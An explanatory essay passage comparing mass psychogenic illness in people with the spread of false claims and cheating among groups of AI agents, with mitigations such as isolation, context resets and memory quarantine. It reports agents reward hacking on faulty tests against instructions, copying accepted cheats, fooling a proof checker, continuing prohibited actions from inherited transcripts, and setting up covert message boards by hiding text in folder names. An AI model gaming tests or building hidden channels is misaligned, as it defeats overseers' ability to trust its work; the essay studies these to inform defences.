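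*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that use this design, with a total of 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the design and planned analysis of each experiment. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report the problem if they could not finish. Some agents cheated anyway by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

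Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 percent in the first round in teams that could open a shared record of one another's work. The simple measure gives an excess of 26 points, but agents could not have copied cheats from the record, because it was still empty in that round.

The cheating came from a sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents, 44 percent cheated, and when he removed it from the teams' instructions, 6 percent did. The shared instruction had caused what looked like an effect of working in a team.

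Cheating did spread once agents had a cheat to copy. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The table uses figures from two of the experiments to separate the effect of the cheat from that of the sentence. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Instructions | Cheated with no cheat in view | Cheated with an accepted cheat in view | Excess |
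|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence about acceptance | 44% | 96% | 52 points |
| Without it | 6% | 81% | 75 points |

The excess is smaller in the first row partly because so many agents cheated without seeing a cheat, which left the cheating rate less room to rise. In a separate test of other models, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

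Some of this effect has little to do with teammates, because a working example was enough for most agents. When Vaid presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it again, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Approval also mattered, but even after an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

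The effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39 percent for new agents that had only the first agent's notes.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

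Only 2 of 314 agents in teams of 7 or 256 cheated when the record was empty, so working in a large group did not itself cause the cheating. Copying does not explain all the cheating either. Some agents in the networks cheated before any neighbor had, and in another test 14 percent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The failures around them may have suggested that honest work was pointless.

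These experiments measure what agents do rather than what they believe. An agent that copies a cheat may have correctly concluded that the test is faulty and that the system will accept the cheat. Some agents did write that earlier records suggested the approach was acceptable, which is a claim about the rules. Vaid also looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for signs that agents saw cheating as permitted, using a measure on which 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission to cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This is suggestive, but to study false beliefs, researchers would need to plant a false claim and count the agents that both repeat it and act on it.

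### True warnings that look like contagion

Comparing agents alone and together shows whether a claim spreads, but not whether it is true. Eighty copies of a model can make the same mistake independently, and a correct warning can spread from one agent to eighty others. An engineer who treats agreement among agents as a sign of contagion may therefore silence agents that are right.

When Vaid ran the test on Claude Opus 5.5 agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, all 84 correctly reported that the test was faulty. Someone who had not opened the test would not see the fault, and could easily mistake 84 nearly identical complaints for a false belief spreading among the agents.

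Warnings are also most useful when they spread. When agents could see an unlabeled cheat, 54 of 84 cheated, but only 18 did so when an honest agent had posted a warning in the team's chat. In the networks, warnings kept the share of cheaters at 12 percent instead of 30. A filter that blocked every unverified claim between agents would have blocked these warnings too.

Delaying a warning can also make it less effective. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did so after the same warning when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. An engineer who holds back a warning while investigating whether the cheating is contagious may release it too late.

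In a similar case at Google DeepMind, one of a group of agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the program that checked them. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes while looking for good techniques, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24 percent of the agents checked the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but had no tools to stop the cheating. The warnings would have been easy to dismiss as a shared panic, especially since groups of agents often overlook a decisive fact that only one member knows.

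The calculation about searching for a poison also applies to warnings like these, with *p* as the chance that the warning is true. Opening the test that 84 agents complain about and working out the right answer may take a few minutes. If ignoring a true warning would do a hundred times as much harm as losing those minutes, the check is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1 percent.

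## What ended human outbreaks

The Psychologist quotes Page and colleagues, who studied British chemical incidents, as recommending reassurance, separation of the ill from the well, few medical procedures and a credible explanation once investigators have good reason to believe that an outbreak is psychogenic. Jones adds that doctors should deliver test results promptly and keep patients away from emergency crews and reporters. Each measure is plausible, but the evidence for it is usually a single outbreak that ended after people had tried several things at once.

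### A village in West Bengal

Chowdhury and Brahma describe such a combination in *An epidemic of mass hysteria in a village in West Bengal* (2005). On July 13, 2003, a man from the village of Ganga Duara and his daughter died, apparently of liver failure, after two weeks of illness. The next morning the man's 19-year-old son, who was crying, felt his limbs tingle and noticed that his palms looked yellow. A neighbor, the wife of the village council's head, said he might have the same infectious disease that had killed his father and sister.

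Within nine hours 11 people had fallen ill, ten of them from the same family. Villagers jumped into ponds to wash off the germs. The next morning two more relatives became ill, and so did two women who were already in the hospital for other reasons and had seen the family there.

Doctors examined the 15 patients, found nothing that explained the symptoms, and sent them home after a couple of days. An epidemiologist, a psychiatrist and a public health specialist went to the village and held a meeting with the local council's help. They explained which disease had killed the father and daughter, and said it was not infectious and the other patients did not have it. The villagers accepted this and began to reassure one another, and nobody else fell ill.

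Chowdhury and Brahma credit the quick response, especially the meeting, with ending the outbreak. But they do not say when the meeting took place, and the last patient fell ill at 10 a.m. on the second day. If the team waited for the test results, new cases may have stopped before the team arrived.

### Separating people and closing the site

Separating patients from other people should limit the spread of symptoms by sight. The case of the two women in the hospital shows that moving patients is not enough if a new group of people can see them.

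In 1518, about 400 residents of Strasbourg began to dance compulsively, some for days. According to Waller (2009), in *Dancing plagues and mass hysteria*, the authorities gathered the dancers in some of the city's most public places instead of separating them, which let the outbreak get out of control. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can know how many people would have danced otherwise.

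An outbreak at a school in rural North Carolina provides better evidence. *Neurology Reviews* reports that ten girls had episodes resembling epilepsy or fainting, which mostly stopped after a two-week holiday. The school calendar set the date of this break, whereas officials usually act when an outbreak is at its worst and likely to decline anyway. But the holiday took the girls away from the building, their lessons and one another at the same time, so it can't show which of these mattered. Jebessa, Deksiso and colleagues (2022) report in *Mass Hysteria among Beneficiary Students of the School-Feeding Program in Addis Ababa* that an outbreak in Kombolcha, Ethiopia, also ended after one to two weeks away from school.

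*Protean nature of mass sociogenic illness* (Bartholomew and Wessely, 2002) suggests closing a school or workplace until tests come back negative. Closure disperses the group, gives investigators time to work, and protects people if there turns out to be a poison.

However, closing a school can make the threat seem more real. *Mass Psychogenic Illness in Haraza Elementary School, Erop District, Tigray, Northern Ethiopia* (Ajemu, Weldearegay and colleagues, 2020) describes a school that closed for three days after 12 pupils fell ill. The outbreak ended, but people thought the illness was infectious, some parents kept their children at home, and some pupils dropped out. Symptoms can also return when a school reopens, as they did in Tennessee even though officials had already checked the building.

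### Test results and explanations

A negative test should remove the reason for fear if people trust whoever announces it. The 1983 poison gas scare in the West Bank seems to have ended this way. At one point, 64 residents of Jenin rushed to doctors because a passing car with a faulty exhaust had given off thick smoke. Bartholomew and Wessely write that negative medical tests discredited the idea of a gas attack and the symptoms quickly stopped. By then the outbreak had lasted about two weeks, so it may already have been fading.

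Doctors sometimes run tests mainly to reassure people. Tarafder and colleagues report that doctors in the Bangladeshi outbreak they studied could tell the cause was psychogenic, but ordered tests anyway because the parents were so anxious. About 83 percent of the guardians blamed poison in a cake, and a doctor who refused to test for poison would probably have convinced few of them otherwise.

Repeated testing is harder to justify because it can prolong suspicion. Treatment can do the same. More than half of the girls in the North Carolina outbreak had taken epilepsy drugs, although brain recordings of four of them showed that their seizures were not epileptic.

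A negative result also leaves people without an explanation. *Chronic mass psychogenic illness among women in Derashe Woreda* (Ayehu, Endriyas and colleagues, 2018) describes an Ethiopian outbreak that had lasted about three and a half years. It began in 2012, when a well-known 43-year-old woman died of breast cancer. By 2015, 120 women had reported similar complaints, mainly breast pain. A medical team examined 92 of them and found no breast cancer.

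Nearby clinics gave out painkillers and antibiotics and passed the problem to higher officials. Health workers told the women that they might not have cancer, but did not adequately explain what was wrong. Of the 97 women in the study, 62 went to traditional healers, some of whom burned the women's breasts with hot metal. Health education from early 2015 persuaded many of the women that they did not have cancer, but left them confused about the cause. The most common explanation was punishment by God.

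Ayehu and colleagues blame the length of the outbreak on scattered care and poor explanations. They may be right, but 50 of the 97 women reportedly fell ill in 2015, so the education did not quickly stop new cases. Their dates are also unreliable. If 50 women had been ill for six months at most, the average illness could have lasted about 16 months at most, but they report 18.6.

In Haraza, too, health workers had no clear explanation. Families turned to holy water and sorcerers, and some blamed a teacher's evil eye. Yet all 12 cases appeared within four days, and each pupil was ill for only one to three days, so poor explanations don't always lead to a long outbreak. Breast pain is common, and a district afraid of cancer would always have more women who had it.

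The team in West Bengal said that the disease was not infectious and also explained the two deaths that had started the fear, whereas the women in Derashe were told only what they did not have.

### Publicity and emergency crews

News coverage can help symptoms spread, and it can lead people to keep treating an outbreak as a mystery after doctors have diagnosed it. Jones therefore advises that only a few people speak to the media and that they all give the same message.

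Publicity was one of several influences on the tic outbreak in Le Roy, New York, the usual example of the harm publicity can do. Ten of the 19 students had clearly identified sources of serious stress, and two had already been diagnosed with a tic disorder, so other students may have had real tics to copy.

If publicity sustained the symptoms, they should have eased as the coverage faded. *Neurology Reviews* dates the cases but not the coverage, so it doesn't show whether this happened. Even if the symptoms and the coverage clearly declined together, it would be hard to tell which caused the other, because reporters lose interest when patients recover. To find out whether avoiding the media helps, researchers would have to compare patients who avoided it with similar patients who did not.

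Large emergency deployments can also seem to confirm a threat. Bartholomew and Wessely warn against responding to every chemical scare in protective suits, and against relying on automatic detectors, which gave 4,500 false alarms during the 1991 Gulf War without one confirmed attack. But a crew that arrives without protection may be exposed to real gas. A large response may also convince people that the place is safe. Wessely raises this possibility in *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness* but does not settle it.

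### Relieving the underlying stress

If prolonged stress causes motor outbreaks, removing it should help more than any announcement. The best example is the five-year outbreak at the strict Malaysian boarding school. Healers occasionally came to exorcise demons, but the attacks continued. In 1987 the girls took hostages at knifepoint and demanded changes. A former prime minister met them and arranged their transfer to a more liberal school, and the outbreak ended.

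An illness that has lasted five years is unlikely to stop by coincidence in the same month that conditions change. But the transfer also took the girls away from the building and the staff, and gave them what they had demanded.

At the Nepalese school that Khatiwada and colleagues studied, a program combined nearly every measure. After prayers and faith healers failed to stop the attacks, doctors held a seminar over five days for students, teachers and families on the psychological nature of the illness. They counseled the girls, taught them breathing exercises, and asked the principal to set aside a separate room for attacks. The school added breaks, changed the timetable and banned corporal punishment.

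Three more girls fell ill in the following week, and none after that. The girls who were already ill recovered more slowly. After a month there were still one or two attacks a day. After three months 6 of the 25 girls were still having them, but by six months the attacks had stopped.

It's not known whether the program worked or, if it did, which part helped. At least 22 of the 25 girls had fallen ill before it began. The case report gives the length of the spread as six weeks in one passage and about two weeks in another, so it's unclear how quickly new cases were still appearing when the program started. The ban on hitting pupils was worthwhile even if it didn't help end the outbreak.

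Harsh treatment has also preceded recovery. In 1906, 21 girls at a school in Chemnitz, Germany, developed trembling hands and arms during writing lessons. The authorities gave them electric shocks and replaced the writing with demanding mental arithmetic, and the trembling soon stopped. Recovery after a treatment doesn't prove that the treatment worked, so the Nepalese recovery is not proof that kindness works.

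### Exorcism at a Singapore factory

An exorcism might prolong an outbreak by reinforcing the belief that a spirit is present. According to some accounts, this happened in factory outbreaks in Singapore, but newspaper reports of the best-known case do not support those accounts.

*Female factory workers in S'pore broke out in mass hysteria* (Chng, 2017) traces the reports from a General Electric factory in January 1973, where women went into trances and screamed. About eight women were affected on January 13, 12 on January 16, 25 on January 17 and 11 on January 19. Workers said a spirit haunted the women's toilet. Malay healers and Buddhist monks came to burn incense and sprinkle holy water, and the newspapers reported no further incidents at the factory.

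The ritual may not have caused this, since the number of women affected had already fallen by more than half between the last two incidents. W. H. Phoon of Singapore's Ministry of Labour studied six such outbreaks between 1973 and 1978, and they typically subsided in about a week. According to some summaries of his work, exorcism failed and sometimes made matters worse. Waller, however, cites Phoon for the claim that ritually slaughtering a goat often ended outbreaks in Malaysia and Singapore.

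A ritual might calm workers if it persuades them that a spirit has left, or frighten them if it persuades them that a spirit was there in the first place. The failures in Nepal and at the Malaysian boarding school show only that rituals do not always work.

### The dispute over candour

Doctors broadly agree that they should tell patients their symptoms are real. They disagree about whether to announce that an illness is psychogenic.

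The argument for candour is old. In 1787, 24 workers at a cotton mill in Lancashire, England, had convulsions and felt they were suffocating. A doctor, St. Clare, declared the illness "merely nervous, easily cured and not introduced by the cotton", and Wessely credits him with ending the outbreak. The seminar in Nepal was similarly frank. Jones warns that if officials offer only reassurance, people may keep worrying about an unknown cause, which leads to more symptoms and more tests.

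The argument against candour is that people hear "psychogenic" as an accusation. In *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness*, Wessely suggests that patients who feel disbelieved can prove their honesty only by staying ill, and he quotes another doctor: "If you have to prove you are ill, you can't get well." When 34 workers on a New York bridge developed symptoms like those in Tennessee, their employer was reluctant to accept a psychogenic diagnosis because it did not want to make light of what had happened to them. Jebessa and colleagues add that parents and the media sometimes reject the diagnosis, which makes returning to school more stressful for children.

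The Tennessee outbreak offers evidence for both sides of the debate over publicly calling an outbreak psychogenic. Officials avoided the label in public, although Wessely believes that many of them had suspected a psychogenic cause from the start. They still faced rumors of a cover-up and reports of continuing symptoms, which counts against reassuring people without giving a diagnosis. But it also shows that mistrust and lasting symptoms can occur without a public label, so the label can't be their only cause. A blunt announcement might have made things better or worse.

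Part of the disagreement comes from combining two outcomes, whether new cases stop and whether people who are already ill recover. Wessely thinks a firm public message will probably prevent new cases but may alienate existing patients and their families. In Nepal, new cases stopped well before the existing patients recovered. Nobody followed a similar group of girls who had not been told, so it is unclear whether candour slowed the patients' recovery.

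Clinicians may be able to explain an outbreak honestly without relying on the label. Jones suggests telling patients that others have the same symptoms and are improving, that anxiety may be contributing, and that they should not expect lasting harm. This seems sensible, but no study has compared different wordings. Expertise does not guarantee success either, since *How Should Mental Health Professionals Respond to Outbreaks of Mass Psychogenic Illness?* (2011) observes that mental health professionals have a history of accidentally making outbreaks worse.

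### What a recovery can show

Most outbreaks end on their own. Keshishian writes that most are short-lived, especially in schools and workplaces, though those in families and communities may last longer. In November 2019, 113 pupils from two schools in Addis Ababa went to the hospital after several felt sick and blamed their breakfast. Nearly a third went only because their school sent them. Jebessa and colleagues report that tests of the food found nothing and that most of the pupils' symptoms cleared up without treatment.

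This makes timing very important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outbreak runs its course in six days and nothing anyone does affects it.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 3 | 8 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

An intervention can seem to fail or succeed because of when it takes place in an outbreak. Suppose daily cases rise from 3 on day 1 to 14 on day 3, then fall to 4 on day 5. A healer's ritual on the evening of day 1 would seem to have made the outbreak worse, and a doctor's talk on the evening of day 3 would seem to have worked, even if neither had any effect. In Nepal, the rituals came before the seminar, so timing could also explain why the rituals seemed to fail and the seminar seemed to succeed.

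When people recover without a particular measure, it shows that the measure isn't always necessary. The outbreak in Haraza, for example, ended without a clear explanation. A recovery after a measure is stronger evidence that the measure worked if the illness had been stable for a long time, as at the Malaysian boarding school, or if something unrelated to the outbreak set the measure's date, as in North Carolina. The evidence is stronger still when symptoms repeatedly stop and return, as they did at the school in Basel. Leaving the grounds clearly helped the girls there, regardless of what about the school made them ill.

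Separating patients from the site and from each other therefore has the best support of these measures. It also fits the experiments in which watching someone fall ill increased symptoms. Basic tests followed by a full explanation have the next best support, mainly from West Bengal and the West Bank, though the timing there leaves doubt about whether they ended the outbreaks. Relieving stress has one strong example among motor outbreaks and little relevance to groups that were not under strain. The case for less publicity and smaller emergency responses rests largely on signs that publicity and large responses start or worsen outbreaks, not on outbreaks that ended because these were reduced.

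Researchers could get better evidence fairly easily by running a trial in Nepal, which has enough affected schools. When an outbreak began, they could randomly assign the school to receive a frank seminar either at once or a week later, then compare the number of new cases in the two groups during that week. Until someone does this, the dispute over candour will probably continue.

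## Separating agents and clearing stored claims

Separation is the best supported of the measures used with people, and it can be much more thorough with agents than with pupils. Engineers decide what each agent reads, and they can restart an agent without any of the text that misled it. However, misleading text often arrives together with text that agents need.

### Cutting the links between agents

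The most direct design stops agents from reading each other's output. If the second agent in the database example never sees the first agent's note, it will try to save its own record and probably succeed.

An isolated agent will also miss anything useful that the others discover. In July 2026, within an hour of the main message board appearing, one of OpenAI's agents suggested how the test generated its flags. Wijk and colleagues report that another agent later confirmed this by extracting the real flag from its own target. Those agents were cheating, but a group repairing a program would benefit from the same division of labor, because agents that can't share what they find must each find every bug alone.

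Blocking only the messages between agents may also achieve little. In Yu and colleagues' simulated web, an agent that accepted a claim from a neighbor could publish an article about it, and agents with no message link to the publisher could then find the article by searching. Effective separation has to cover shared files and search results too.

Engineers may also believe they have separated agents when they haven't. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 ways of running agents on tests. One popular tool, mini-SWE-agent, gives each agent its own container, a closed-off space for running programs, but by default puts the containers on the same network. The researchers started a small service in one container and used another container to read three new pieces of text from it. Switching off the second container's network blocked the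 transfer, as did a different system that gave each project its own network.

No language model took part in this test, and the researchers supplied the address, so the test shows only that a path existed. The July incident shows that agents can find such paths themselves. Switching off the network is a reliable fix, but then the agent can't install software or look anything up.

### Agents that have not seen the claim

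A milder design lets most agents communicate but keeps a few away from the shared notes. If two of the twenty agents never read the notes and both save their records, the coordinator has good evidence that the database is not read-only. The separated agents will repeat some work that others have finished. If they are copies of the same model as the rest, their agreement with the group is also weak evidence for a claim.

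Engineers can get some of the same benefit by having every agent answer before it sees any other answers. The best test of this is in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026). "Benign" means that no agent was trying to deceive the others. Groups of three agents answered questions about common sense, morals and facts. None, one, two or all three of them first read a short passage supporting a wrong answer.

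The agents then debated for three to five rounds. The group's answer was the majority answer under voting and the last speaker's final answer under consensus. For comparison, the researchers also took three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of agents exposed to the passage, and used the majority answer without any debate.

Reading a false passage lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. Among agents that had not read it, taking the majority of three answers changed accuracy by at most 4 points compared with one agent, and adding a debate changed it by at most another 4. When all three agents had read the passage, the group was 16 to 45 points less accurate after debating than a single agent that had not read it.

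The value of debate depended on how many agents were exposed:

- With one exposed agent, debate was never significantly better than counting separate answers. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse under voting.
- With two or three exposed agents, debate was better by up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus for two of the three models. The third model, Llama-3.3-70B, improved only in some cases and did worse on common-sense questions.

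So a group with one misinformed member does fairly well mainly because the others outvote it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a question has two possible answers, unexposed agents are wrong 20 percent of the time, exposed agents are wrong 60 percent of the time, and all three agents answer independently.

| Exposed agents, out of three | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
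| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 65% |

With one exposed agent, the majority is wrong much less often than that agent would be alone, even though no agent has changed its answer. But the majority is wrong slightly more often than a single unexposed agent, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. If engineers know which agents have read a doubtful note, they may get better results by leaving those agents out of the vote.

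Unexposed majorities seldom corrected exposed agents. In groups of five, 10 to 36 percent of the exposed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Becker and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the first version that majorities "can often steer misinformed agents back toward correct answers", but they removed this claim when they revised the paper.

Unexposed agents adopted a dissenting answer from an exposed agent no more often than one from another unexposed agent. Speaking order made a large difference, however. Other agents adopted the exposed agent's answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17 percent when it spoke first.

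When one agent was exposed, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than consensus on moral questions for all three models, and on common-sense questions for one of them, mostly because consensus sometimes left the decision to the exposed agent. When all three agents were exposed, consensus matched voting or was up to 9 points more accurate. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend voting when a minority is misinformed and consensus when a majority is.

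That advice is hard to apply, because engineers rarely know how many agents a false claim has reached. It also doesn't fit the results for groups of five well. In those groups, consensus was at least as accurate as voting in all but two of the combinations tested, including some where only a minority of agents had been exposed. For one model, this was largely because the software couldn't read some of the votes.

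Separate answers seem the better default when false claims are rare. They also use fewer tokens (pieces of text), roughly 1,000 to 5,000 per question compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for a debate. But without a debate, the group loses the chance to recover when most members are misinformed. Engineers could keep that chance by recording separate answers first and then allowing a debate, which would at least show when the debate had changed the result.

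The experiment probably overstates the harm from an average false claim, since the debates used only passages that AI judges had confirmed as misleading. Adding a sentence that warned the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all the agents were exposed, and it did no measurable harm when the information was true.

### Restarting with an empty context

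Pupils who go home still remember what they saw, and no treatment can completely erase that memory. Restarting an agent with an empty context can completely remove a claim from it, unless the claim is also in a file or in the model itself.

Telling an agent to forget is much less effective. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user push a model toward a wrong answer with growing insistence, then tried various ways to undo the effect. He tested seven fairly small models on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. A combination counted as recovered only if, on all five measures, the model's answers were nearly the same as without the pressure.

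| What the model had before it when it answered again | Recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Whole conversation, plus an instruction to ignore the user's claim | 2 |
| Whole conversation, plus the user's admission of being wrong | 2 |
| Whole conversation, plus a request to verify the answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary of the conversation | 11 |
| A rebuilt statement of the task | 12 |
| Nothing from the conversation | 14 |

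On the harder questions, for example, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9 percent before the pressure and 92 percent after it. When the user told it to ignore everything said earlier, the probability fell only to 75 percent. Larger models sometimes did much better. For Qwen2.5-14B on questions about common misconceptions, the same instruction lowered the probability of the wrong answer from 93 percent to 11 percent, close to the original 8 percent.

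The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising. A model that sees none of the conversation gets almost the same prompt as a model that was never under pressure, so it should give almost the same answers. The failures in the first three rows are more informative. In five of the worst-affected combinations, removing only the most insistent message reduced the excess probability of the wrong answer from 46 points to 41. It fell to about zero only when all the user's attempts at persuasion were removed.

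These were single models under pressure from a user, not groups of agents. The conversations also contained the models' own wrong answers, so the models may have been sticking to what they had already said. An agent in a group has the same problem, though, because its earlier statements stay in its context.

Another reason to restart comes from *Why Retrying Fails*, which models an agent that must complete a series of steps without an error. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) assumes that a failed attempt left in the context makes errors more likely on the next attempt. With *T* steps and an error rate of ε per step, the chance of success is

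$$p = (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If an agent's error rate per step is 2 percent with a clean context and 5 percent after a failed attempt, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 67 percent if it restarts and 36 percent if it tries again in the same context. These rates are invented, and restarting helps here only because of the assumption that a failed attempt raises the error rate, but small differences per step add up over a long task.

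A restart also destroys work in progress, so an agent that has spent six hours on a bug loses its correct conclusions along with the false one. The neutral summary could preserve the correct conclusions. Shnaidman's summaries were written to exclude the user's unsupported claims, but in a working system the agent that writes the summary may believe the false claim and could easily list "database is read-only" among the facts.

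Passing on the full transcript is worse still. Wu and colleagues gave agents a transcript in which a predecessor was about to take a prohibited action, and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, the agents carried out prohibited actions in 40 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent on normal tasks. The transcripts contained harmful plans rather than mistakes, so these figures can't be applied directly to false beliefs. They do suggest that replacing an agent does little good if the new one receives the old transcript.

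### Deleting a claim from shared memory

A restarted agent will pick up the claim again if it opens a file that still contains it. Deleting the original note may not be enough, because the coordinator may have already summarized it, another agent may have written instructions for avoiding the database, and a third may have changed the program to save records elsewhere.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes deleting a stored claim as a cascade through everything derived from it. This requires provenance, a record of where each claim came from and what evidence, if any, supported it. Summaries often destroy that record. If a summary combines ten notes without naming them and one note is false, nobody can tell which sentences depended on it.

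*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that first hides everything derived from a bad source, then rebuilds and restores only what the remaining sources support. Agents' measured exposure to invalid memories was 70 to 94 percent without such repairs and zero with them. The system recovered more than 90 percent of the material that a complete rebuild would have saved, at 57 to 76 percent of the cost. But in the experiments it had a complete record of which memories had influenced which, and few real systems are likely to have one.

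Even deleting every copy of a false claim doesn't supply the right answer. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to name a new button on a web page. The button's label was "Attach to Private Task", but three stored memories gave it as "Add to Private Task". Some repair methods deleted all three memories but still failed to recover the correct label, and one of them produced the same wrong label again. The paper's own method checked the page again, got the label right and kept the sound memories. This is a single case chosen to illustrate that method, but the problem is general, because the agent still has to answer the question after the claim is deleted and may answer it the same way as before.

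A false belief can also have effects outside the memory. *MemTX* (2026) proposes a system that withdraws a false belief and quarantines the summaries and shared copies that came from it. If an agent has already paid a refund because of the belief, the system can only record that it may be unable to reverse the payment. Unlike deletion, quarantine lets engineers restore a claim that turns out to be true and study how a false one spread.

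### The message board that came back

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally did something close to a restart and a deletion. Its agents had been leaving messages for one another on a server meant for software packages. On July 4 their activity overloaded the server, and on July 6 the company replaced it, which erased the messages. OpenAI calls the erasure a "side effect" of a security repair. The company also blocked some routes the agents had used and removed the shared password from new runs.

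Testing resumed on July 7 with new agents. The old messages were gone and the new agents had nothing from the old board in their contexts, but communication still returned within about a day. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, some of the agents were exchanging messages through the new server. At about 23:00, another agent, unaware of those messages, used a different method, hiding text in folder names, to set up what became the main board.

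This resembles the second wave at Warren County High School, when people fell ill again after the building reopened. But the students there remembered the first wave, while the new agents had no memory of the old board. The schools in Nepal that had repeated outbreaks for 10 to 12 years might be a closer comparison, because most of their pupils must have left and been replaced in that time. But older pupils could still have told younger ones about the spirits.

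Impossible tasks probably helped to bring the board back, since the test still included them and the board's founder was stuck on one. Training is another likely cause. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model trained while an earlier board existed, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Erasing messages does not remove a habit stored in the model. The record can't show how much each cause contributed, because OpenAI did not run the same model on solvable tasks alone.

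The record also doesn't show that a false belief returned. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before July 6. They say it shows agents helping one another on a board, and they mention no belief about a grader that reads transcripts. The earlier agents may have held that belief or may never have thought of it. OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, so investigators may still be able to find out.

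Later events show two ways a cleared belief could return. One is through files. After July 13, a later set of agents found the main board still in place. What the first agents had written was enough for the later ones to adopt their method of signing messages to prove who had sent them.

Copies of the same model can also reach the same idea independently. The agents started two boards within six hours, and they seem to have invented personal mailboxes twice, about five hours apart. The belief about the grader would have been easy to reinvent even if every message about the grader had been deleted, because any agent that read the published paper online could infer it.

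### What to do first

Some of these designs have better evidence than others. Becker and colleagues tested separate answers in groups, but only small ones. The evidence for empty contexts comes from single models, and the evidence for cascading deletion comes from systems with unusually good records. Keeping a few agents unexposed as a standing check is still only a proposal, and so is combining any of these measures to clear a false belief from a large group of working agents.

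The easiest measures should come at the start, before anyone suspects a false claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that an established belief is harder to remove than to prevent, and having agents give their first answers separately takes little effort. Permanent separation makes sense when agents don't need to cooperate, as in OpenAI's test, but otherwise it would remove the main reason for having a group.

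Once engineers have good reason to think a claim is false, it is better to pause the group, then quarantine the note containing the claim and everything derived from it, and only then restart the agents that were exposed. If engineers delete the note while agents that have read it are still running, those agents may write it again, and if they restart the agents first, the new ones will read the old note. Agents that never read the note can keep their work.

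Engineers should also deal with whatever prompted the claim before they restart the agents. If the network still drops every few minutes, new agents will get the same error and may draw the same conclusion. Engineers can test whether the problem remains by starting two or three agents without the old notes. If those agents also report that the database is read-only, restarting the rest will not help.

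## Correcting a false belief and checking it independently

Restarting an agent removes a false claim, but it also removes any useful work around it. Engineers can instead leave the agent running and give it better information, such as a correction, the result of an independent check, or a record of where the claim came from. They can also make agents more skeptical of one another from the start.

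### Corrections from a trusted source

In Tennessee, officials announced that the tests were normal and the school was safe. The equivalent for agents is a message telling them all that a claim is false. Yu and colleagues tested this on their simulated web, where one agent promoted claims about things that did not exist. They tried two precautions from the start and two corrections from round 6, after the agent had stopped promoting the claims. All the agents ran on the small model Qwen3-8B and could message one another freely.

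| Measure | Agents that accepted the claim | Claims that the whole group accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official" labels on the genuine web pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The corrections worked much better than the precautions, but the comparison is not fair. Both corrections named the false claim, so someone had to know about it already, whereas the precautions were general. The labels also had little chance of working, because the genuine pages never mentioned the invented thing. For example, an official page about Xiaomi's wristbands does not contradict an article about a new one.

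The direct message probably worked better than the refuting articles because agents saw only the top three search results, and refutations competed for those places with articles promoting the claim. After the message, the whole group still accepted the claim in 11 percent of cases, and about one agent in five did in the remaining groups. The experiment ended after five rounds of correction, so it can't show whether the agents who still accepted the claim would have persuaded the others again.

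The evidence for correcting a claim early is weaker than it looks, though doing so still seems sensible. Xie and colleagues argue that a group becomes harder to correct as an error spreads into its plans and code. In their test, the error had affected an average of 1.0 rounds of work when the correction came at step 2, and 3.9 when it came at step 6. These figures measure how much work the agents had already built on the error, which nearly always grows with time. They don't show that agents resisted a late correction more than an early one.

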